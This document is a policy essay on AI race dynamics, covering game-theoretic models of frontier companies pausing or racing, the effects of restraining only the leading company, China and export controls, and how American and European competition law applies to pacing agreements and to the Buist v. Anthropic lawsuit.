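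In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk, which agrees with the earlier result. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms are competing. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

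### Companies that can respond to each other

Real companies adjust their speed repeatedly while watching their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant rate g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is beyond what that knowledge can handle, there is a chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause because the firm still has the AI it already built.

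Whether the firms race depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from moving ahead. In the model, a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. The effective hazard is a single number that summarises the danger of racing.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects restraint.
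- Above (1 − g)α, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

When restraint works, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety allows. Slowing the leader can therefore be the first step towards a safe outcome, depending on what the firms do once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down for a rival that never stops racing. The leader ends up with slightly less than if it had raced from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448, relative to its initial profits). A rule that applied only to the leader and expired when the rival caught up would leave nothing to restrain either company.

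Fudenberg and Koh also find that if a firm can hide its internal models for long enough, it can break an understanding to go slowly and build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of danger, firms keep going slowly only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay.

The two results conflict because the races differ. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes only one choice, and a team that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions. In the newer result, firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival sprint can react, which makes sprinting less attractive. Frontier developers compete over many models, so the newer result fits them better.

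### A pausing leader and a sprinting follower

A race between states is the subject of a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two rivals would each choose to pause out of self-interest. Their model has four parameters:

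- Δ, the gap in capability between the leader and the follower.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of winning safely. It can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be worse than defeat.
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

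In this model, each of two states either pauses or races. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers, though median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

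There are four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The table applies the paper's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | C = 1.5 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
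|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 73% | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 88% | Subversion | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
| 95% | Subversion | Subversion | Safe Harmony |

Narrowing the gap can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. When C is 1.5, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning pauses. The follower sprints and wins 38 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If the leader's chance of winning falls to 73 percent, it no longer dares to pause, so both race and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15 percent. When C is 3, the same narrowing turns Subversion into Trust. The risk then disappears if the two sides agree to pause, but rises to 15 percent if they don't.

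A rule that applied only to the leader would impose Subversion by law, because it would stop the leader and leave the follower free to race. In this model, that is still a little safer than a race between equals. The follower would win 82 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent instead of 15. But the improvement depends on both sides being equally careless when they race. If the follower is much more careless than the leader, stopping the leader can increase the danger.

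Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose once, have only two options and act as single decision-makers. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. American companies, unlike states, have a government that can enforce an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that controlling one between countries is much harder.

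*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. If a catastrophe would strike both sides whoever caused it, each side faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets the other move first, so both race however terrible the catastrophe would be. In the Leuven model, fear does restrain states, because a state that pauses may still win and its AI would then be safe. The two models differ on whether holding back lowers the chance of disaster. A leader has little reason to wait if it expects a reckless rival to build the same thing a few months later.

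### What a company does with its lead

The case for protecting a company's lead depends on the company using that lead to work on safety. The company could instead train a larger model, win more customers, or, as in Cotra's scenario, develop capabilities that no government can check. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader never pauses if safety knowledge is far enough behind, because it prefers keeping its lead to avoiding the risk of disaster.

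An experiment on racing behaviour partly supports both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people racing in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. The odds of an unsafe choice were also about 1.8 times as high when their opponent had just made one.

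Players were more likely to play safe when ahead if both players had just played safe. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction. If companies behaved similarly, a lead would make a careful company more careful but would not make a careless company safer. The evidence is weak. The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered predictions, and the finding about position came from later exploration of the data and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were also risking their own winnings, not a disaster that would harm everyone.

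Companies' records are mixed too. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, but in a year when AI was speeding up its research. Amodei's claim that a careful leader improves its rivals rests largely on recruiting. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He says this works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, so a company that lost first place would lose only part of its influence.

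A leader with poor controls is dangerous however far ahead it is. OpenAI left monitors off before the Hugging Face attack, and a longer lead would not have changed that. Slowing a company with poor controls could reduce risk even if a rival overtook it, as long as the rival was more careful.

So slowing only the leader is likely to help when four conditions hold:

1. The leader would otherwise use its lead to gain power, or its controls are too poor for extra time to make it safe.
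2. The next company is at least as careful, or the wait is short enough that it cannot take over.
3. The leader uses the wait to fix something that officials can check.
4. Some limit or agreement keeps the companies from sprinting once they are close together.

A safety setback makes the first condition more likely, but it gives no information about the next company's controls. The second condition is especially hard to establish because a rival may have an internal model stronger than any that officials have tested.

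### China

The most common political objection to any American slowdown is that China would take the lead. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

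Amodei agrees with much of this. In his November essay, he insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation. Unlike the administration, he thinks that the United States can slow down and stay ahead, and that it should seek an agreement with China as it slows.

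In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by China's Communist Party, as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The complaint has some basis, because the plan does aim to keep China behind. Still, the two governments have found something to cooperate on. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

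The objection is stronger against some restraints than others. The table adds a Chinese developer, seven months behind the American leader, to the opening example. Every company moves at the same steady pace unless a rule stops it.

| Restraint | Frontier postponed by | Position in the United States afterwards | American lead over China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | Leader 4 months ahead | 7 months |
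| Leader waits 3 months | 3 months | Leader 1 month ahead | 4 months |
| Leader waits 6 months | 4 months | Rival 2 months ahead | 3 months |
| All American companies wait 3 months | 3 months | Leader 4 months ahead | 4 months |
| All American companies wait 6 months | 6 months | Leader 4 months ahead | 1 month |
| American and Chinese companies wait 6 months | 6 months | Leader 4 months ahead | 7 months |

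If only the leading company has to wait a long time, the United States loses less of its lead than if all its companies wait equally long, because the company that overtakes the leader is also American. This is the best argument for restraining only one company. The gain is smaller, though, because the frontier is delayed by four months instead of six.

The table may overstate how much of its lead over China the United States would lose. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and published research, so they might slow down if American companies did. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow the development of open models elsewhere too, though its author calls this speculation. If half of China's progress depended on new American models, a six-month wait by all American companies would leave the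 United States four months ahead instead of one.

That reply works less well for a leader-only rule. If one American company stopped, Chinese developers could go on learning from the others. They could also spend months distilling models already on sale, so they wouldn't slow down at once. *America First* also suggests that companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally. That might preserve the American lead, but only a few companies would have the most capable AI, and outsiders would be even less able to see it.

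Critics also question how much a Chinese lead would matter. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh these.

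In the Leuven model, this is a dispute about W, the winner's advantage. Trump's and Bessent's remarks imply a W close to 1. For two equal rivals with σ at 0.1, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause becomes stable from about 1.6 to 0.8. Beliefs about the winner's advantage can also produce the race that each side fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

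Chip export controls are meant to give the United States room to slow down. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic, where he works, holds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls. If controls slow Chinese companies' research, American companies can slow down for longer before losing their lead.

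Sinha notices a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. He describes Amodei's plan as a case of Subversion, and points out that in the Leuven model the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the follower's incentives, but having fewer chips also makes the follower less likely to win. If chip controls raised the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 95 percent in the earlier example, the follower would still sprint, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from about 6 to 3 percent.

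Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing misuse of AI to slowing China, with sweeping export controls from October 2022. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that Amodei's case for controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". Sinha adds that every measure that slows China also slows other countries, including India.

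An agreement would also need verification. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Sinha argues that a limit on AI that improves itself has the same problem, since a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying restraint as well as joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. Until such methods exist, an American government can enforce limits on its own companies much more reliably than on China's.

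### One company or every company near the frontier

A rule that binds every company near the frontier removes the main penalty for caution. According to Financial Express, a company that spends six more months on safety tests while its rivals continue can lose its technological lead. If they all have to meet the same requirement, no company gains by skipping it. A careful leader keeps its lead, even if the delay lasts longer than the time by which it was ahead.

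Unlike a general rule, a leader-only rule also gives companies a reason to avoid taking the lead or to hide it. If being first brings a six-month wait, a company does better to stay just behind, or to appear behind by keeping its best model internal and unreported. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capability of this kind makes restraint harder to sustain. The lead also changes hands often, so the rule would keep applying to a different company.

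A general rule can still slow the leader first. Suppose no company may go beyond a certain level of capability until it has shown that its safeguards work. The leader reaches that level first and needs six months to meet the requirement. Its rival reaches it four months later and has to meet the same standard, so it cannot go further with weaker safeguards. The rule slows the leader because of what its models can do, so nobody has to estimate its lead.

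General limits also address part of the fear of concentrated power. Much of the danger in a short lead is that research could suddenly speed up and widen the gap in capability, which a limit that prevented the speedup would avoid. But such a limit would not close a gap that was already dangerous, and restraining one company remains the more direct remedy there.

Equal rules may still favour companies that are already large, which was David Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan. Sinha thinks requiring certificates for particular capabilities "freezes the rank order at the moment of adoption". Whether having fewer competitors is worse depends on the danger. In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams make an accident less likely, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some settings. But with fewer companies, there are also fewer rivals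 to check one that misuses its power, so a general rule that made accidents rarer could strengthen the power argument.

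## What competition law can and cannot do

Competition law already lets governments act against a company with too much power. It forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping a dominant position, but it does not forbid being ahead or using one model to build a better one.

### When a lead breaks the law

In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof of monopoly power and of a deliberate effort to gain or keep it by means other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company that wins with a better product may charge monopoly prices. In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, but not to hold one. European law is stricter about what a dominant company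 may do, because unfairly high prices can count as abuse.

To bring a case against a frontier developer, a government would first have to define the market that the developer dominates. Officials usually ask whether a product's only seller could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10 percent. If the increase would be unprofitable because customers would switch to an alternative, that alternative belongs in the same market. The answer may differ for chatbots, coding agents and the model access that software companies buy. A model that a company uses only internally fits none of these markets, because nobody buys it and its owner has no market share to measure. American guidelines on intellectual property allow officials to treat research and development as a market and count the companies capable of comparable work. Officials would then have to compare the companies' internal models, which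 nobody has done publicly.

The next issue is dominance. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. European courts presume dominance at 50 percent. David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and capability, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). But American courts have mostly refused to combine two rivals' shares to find a monopoly. Article 102 does cover dominance by "one or more" companies if they act together in the market, but this would be hard to show for OpenAI and Anthropic because they keep taking first place from each other.

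A charge of attempted monopolisation requires less market power than a charge of monopolisation. The government must show exclusionary conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. A self-reinforcing lead would be good evidence of that probability, but the government would still have to prove exclusionary conduct.

A leading developer could commit an abuse by signing exclusive contracts that tie up the supply of chips, paying phone makers to keep rival assistants off their phones, or forcing customers to take its AI along with a product they already need. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that enforcers in the United States, the EU and Britain are all pursuing this last practice, called bundling. Bundling mainly tempts companies with large older businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, so these cases could restrain a follower but not the leader.

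Of the conduct that competition law covers, refusing to sell is the closest to what the power argument is about. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. American courts have occasionally punished a monopolist for ending a profitable arrangement with a rival, as in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), but Anthropic was nowhere near a monopoly, and a company that has never sold its internal model has no arrangement to end. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was sceptical of forcing even monopolists to share with rivals. European courts may order access when a rival cannot do without it and a refusal would eliminate all competition. They have relaxed that test for platforms built to be open to others, but an internal model isn't such a platform. Keeping the best model internal is therefore probably lawful in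 both the United States and Europe, although it is the power argument's main concern.

Scholars and lobbyists disagree about whether officials should act before any company dominates. The think tank ITIF argues in *Antitrust and AI* (2025) that AI has many competitors at every level and that newcomers keep overtaking incumbents. Barnett (2026) calls intervention based on predicted harm "precrime antitrust". Ketan Ahuja, by contrast, argued in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Antitrust Risks in the OpenAI Windsurf Deal* that many of today's problems with large technology platforms arose because officials let those markets consolidate early.

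The record of frontier AI so far supports ITIF's position. But the sceptics' advice to wait assumes that officials will have time to act later, and antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won remedies in September 2025, while the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands nine times in just over three years. A case that started when a lead became self-reinforcing would probably end long after the company had secured its advantage.

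### Rules that apply before any abuse

The EU and Britain have tried to solve this problem for large platforms with rules that apply in advance. Once officials designate a company, it must follow a list of duties whether or not anyone has proved an abuse.

The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has annual sales of at least €7.5 billion in Europe or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must be one of ten types, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. A chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and the Act already applies to AI features within the services it covers. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify how Google must give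 competing AI services access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses.

Britain's law is more flexible. Its Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in any digital activity where the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. When the authority designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI summaries and AI Mode in search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which it promised to keep under review. The authority could in principle designate a frontier developer, but it would have to look at least five years ahead to judge whether the company's power was entrenched. That would be difficult, because few people in AI would trust a forecast even a few months ahead.

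Neither regime covers frontier models as such in 2026. Even if lawmakers added them, the tests count users and sales, so a company with the world's most capable AI could fall outside the rules by keeping the model internal. The duties also would not fit the safety argument, since they concern fair treatment of rivals and business customers. A law could still use the method of designating a company in advance and attaching duties to its position, with measured capability or research spending as the test instead.

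### What the remedies would do to speed and safety

If a government won a case against a leading developer, it could ask for several remedies. These would affect the pace of AI very differently, and some would make the leader faster.

In the Google search case, the government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused, but he barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and Gemini, and ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on how people use search. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search during the case. He wrote that deciding on remedies meant having to "gaze into a crystal ball". Google appealed in January 2026.

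Shared data of this kind would help large followers only a little, because the benefits of user data diminish quickly. The more useful precedent is the order's condition that competitors get the data only if they meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. A court or regulator that ordered a leading AI company to share something could likewise require recipients to pass safety audits, so that the remedy would not speed up a careless rival.

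A government could require the leading AI company, or a cloud company allied with it, to rent chips to rivals on fair terms. Because chip supply is nearly fixed over a few months, this would mostly shift computing power from the leader to its rivals, slowing the leader and narrowing its lead. A rule that restricted only the leader would have much the same effect, and in both cases it is uncertain whether the rivals are more careful than the leader.

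**Licensing.** The best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of America's telephones. The Justice Department sued in 1949, complaining that Bell shut other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 decree that settled the case, Bell kept its monopoly but had to license all its existing patents for free, about 7,800 in total, including those on the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures how much other companies built on Bell's inventions by comparing later patents' citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that the decree did not touch. A 2017 version of the study put the increase in citations at 17 percent over the first five years, mainly from young and small companies. But the researchers found no effect within telecommunications,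 where Bell could still shut competitors out.

If the same pattern held in AI, licensing a leader's methods would produce many new uses of AI but little new competition at the frontier, as long as the leader kept its advantage in chips or customers. That would be tolerable for safety but would disappoint anyone worried about the leader's power. The comparison is loose, however, because a patent is already public and a licence only gives permission to use it. Frontier developers rely on secrets, and no court could make them secret again after an order to disclose them. Foreign rivals would learn them too if any licensee had weak security.

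**Cloud partnerships.** The large cloud companies own parts of the developers they supply. Microsoft has about 27 percent of OpenAI and rights to its technology until 2032, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet have large holdings in Anthropic. A ban on exclusive supply would let a developer buy chips from more sellers and go faster, while a ban on investment would slow it down by taking away money for chips.

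American authorities have made little use of either. In the search case, the Justice Department first proposed that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences. ChatGPT customers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but let other claims proceed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

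**Break-up.** If a government split up an AI company, both successors could have a full copy of the best model, but they would have to divide the researchers and the chips. If labour and computing power count equally, as in Cotra's calculation from METR's results, a company with half of each does research at half the speed. A break-up could therefore slow the leading project more than any other remedy discussed here. It would also leave two companies racing with identical models and no lead, each with half the original safety staff. If they shared nothing, they would spend part of their effort repeating each other's experiments.

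### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra proposes requiring companies to put any model they use internally on sale to everyone. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have a third party check compliance with both rules.

Forcing the leader to sell access to its AI would weaken a self-reinforcing lead by letting rivals use the same AI to speed up their own research. In the earlier example, better AI made the leader about 20 percent faster than a rival with equal computing power. If the rival could rent that AI from the first day, the leader's only remaining advantage would be what it knew about its next model. Rivals could also distil the model, training their own models on its outputs. For this to work, the law would have to control the price and terms of sale. Otherwise the company could charge a billion dollars a month,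 or forbid customers to use the model for AI research.

The rule has a serious drawback. Anthropic held back a Mythos-class model from February to June while it built protections against hacking. Under a simple version of Cotra's rule, it would have had to sell the model in February or stop using it. Research would speed up across the industry instead of mainly at the leading company, and people with bad intentions would get the strongest models months sooner.

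A rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would have a different effect if the law also banned the sale of models that had not passed certain safety tests. A company could then use no model internally that was too dangerous to sell, so the rule would slow internal research. This may be the rule's best form, since it addresses both the concern about one company pulling ahead and the concern about safety. It would also hinder safety researchers, who need to study dangerous models before anyone knows how to make them safe. An exception for safety work would require somebody to check what counts as safety work. A narrower version could require sale only to buyers who pass a security review, or only to government agencies, but this would leave ordinary competitors behind.

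A competition authority would have to prove an abuse before it could impose Cotra's rule today. Holding a model back is probably lawful, so the rule would need new legislation.

### Frontier AI as a natural monopoly

All these remedies assume that the market can support several competitors, which some economists doubt. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more. Training a model costs a fixed amount F however many people use it, and each answer then costs c. One company spends F + cQ to produce Q answers, while two companies that share the same customers spend 2F + cQ, so the second training run looks like waste. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly for this reason. They wanted competition authorities to stop such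 a monopoly from spreading into the businesses that use AI, and regulators to set standards for the quality and safety of the models.

Taken further, the argument leads to treating a frontier developer as a utility, like a water or electricity company. The government would accept having one or a few suppliers, set their prices and safety standards, and require them to serve all customers equally. This is attractive for safety because a monopolist has no domestic rivals to race. A regulator could also set the pace of development as a condition of the licence.

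The main objection is that the monopoly has not appeared. At least four American companies have paid for frontier training runs, and several Chinese companies are within a year of them. High fixed costs produce a monopoly only if they are large compared with the market. Suppose customers pay the industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. If each company must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market has room for up to six companies, and fewer if they cut prices to win customers. If that cost rises to $40 billion, the market has room for only one. Training costs have risen quickly, but so has revenue. Competitors also try different methods, so a second training run is not entirely wasteful.

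A utility regulator would struggle with frontier AI because models go out of date within months, whereas electricity hardly changes. Averch and Johnson showed in 1962 that when prices are set to guarantee a return on investment, a regulated company may buy too much capital, because its permitted profit grows with the capital it owns. A frontier developer's main capital is data centres, so a badly designed price rule would reward it for building more of the computing power that pacing is supposed to limit. Making one company the official supplier would also remove the rivals who might otherwise check its power, which could worsen the concentration of power that regulation was meant to address.

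### Faster rivals or less racing

Competition regulators usually consider it a success when rivals get faster. Gail Slater, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, described free competition as the engine of American innovation, from semiconductors to smartphones, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025). She wanted the United States to win the AI race through open markets and warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security.

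Helping followers catch up works against pacing, because faster followers make it harder for any company to slow down. Cotra writes that keeping several companies at the same level would stop one from gaining too much power, but that a tighter race leaves less slack for work on alignment and control.

The law treats some forms of slowness as an offence. Article 102 lists "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers" as an abuse. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be holding back a riskier technology rather than a safer one, and a dominant company that slowed down alone could probably plead safety as a justification. But both the treaty and the fine rest on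 the assumption that customers benefit when technology advances.

Some measures conflict with safety less than others. Banning exclusive chip contracts limits a leader's power without giving companies much more reason to rush, while ordering the leader to give a rival its training methods closes the gap at once. A competition authority that cared about safety could prefer remedies like the ban. It would need a legal duty to do so, because competition officials lack the expertise and, in most countries, the authority to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against slower product development.

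### What companies may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see an agreement to slow capability development as a plain restriction of output, which is condemned in the same way as price fixing. Courts would apply the more lenient rule of reason to a joint investment in safety research if each company set its own timetable.

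The table combines Holland & Knight's analysis with that in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What the companies do | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Ask Congress together for limits on everyone | Lawful |
| Give embedded evaluators access, each on its own | Lawful |
| Share details of attacks, weaknesses and defences | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices, output and plans |
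| Test models or do safety research together | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| Agree on technical standards | Depends on the purpose and on whether rivals are shut out |
| Agree on release dates, training compute or pace | Serious risk, whatever the motive |

Companies already use some of this freedom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information in 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect rivals who distil their models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. They were unsure how much they could lawfully share. This cooperation protects the companies' secrets, but it also closes one of the main routes followers use to catch up. AI Central points to a similar problem with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding flaws in critical software. Members got access to the Mythos model when nobody else could, and a critic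 argued in April that the arrangement might break section 1. Safety cooperation among leading companies can widen their lead even when each part of it is sensible.

The government caused part of the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 "without providing any replacement guidance", as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained when it asked for new guidance on AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One proposal would protect research collaborations with less than 25 percent of a market, which would not cover a collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic if Sacks is right that they form a duopoly.

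### The waiver and the lawsuit

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least enable talks between the companies, and wrote that it would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption from liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as described in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

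Almost nobody in charge of enforcement liked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was very suspicious of requests for both regulation and an exemption, because companies would get barriers against newcomers and permission to coordinate, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write rules under an exemption. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two officials from the Biden administration, also saw no need for one. Kanter said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies could talk about safety without an exemption.

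Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse. They propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

These critics are right that the law already permits most safety work. Their argument is weaker when applied to slowing development. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without anyone's permission, and either company may lawfully do so alone. But if each wants a promise from the other before it slows down, that promise would be an agreement that could violate section 1.

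On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California under the Sherman Act. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public support as acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark that the talks needed a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. They want an order against the slowdown and three times their losses, which they measure by the reduced value of their subscriptions.

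The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing privately that competition has become too dangerous, CBS News reports. They do not claim that the safety fears are invented. They also accept that a company may slow down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

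They have a strong precedent on that point. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for a project before the client chose an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a restraint cannot be defended on the grounds that competition itself is harmful, even where safety is at stake. Only Congress can make that exception. The case for pacing is that competition makes AI dangerous, which is the kind of argument the Court rejected.

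The subscribers' legal theory is much stronger than their evidence. Executives who publicly agree that an industry should slow down have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and courts require more than similar behaviour to infer a conspiracy. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is harder to show because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models within nine weeks of the complaint. Still, the suit may discourage companies from pausing openly, since a lawyer could present any later pause, including Anthropic's in November, as part of the alleged conspiracy.

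The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers in November without names or numbers. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for setting anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would have to consider every other social goal too.

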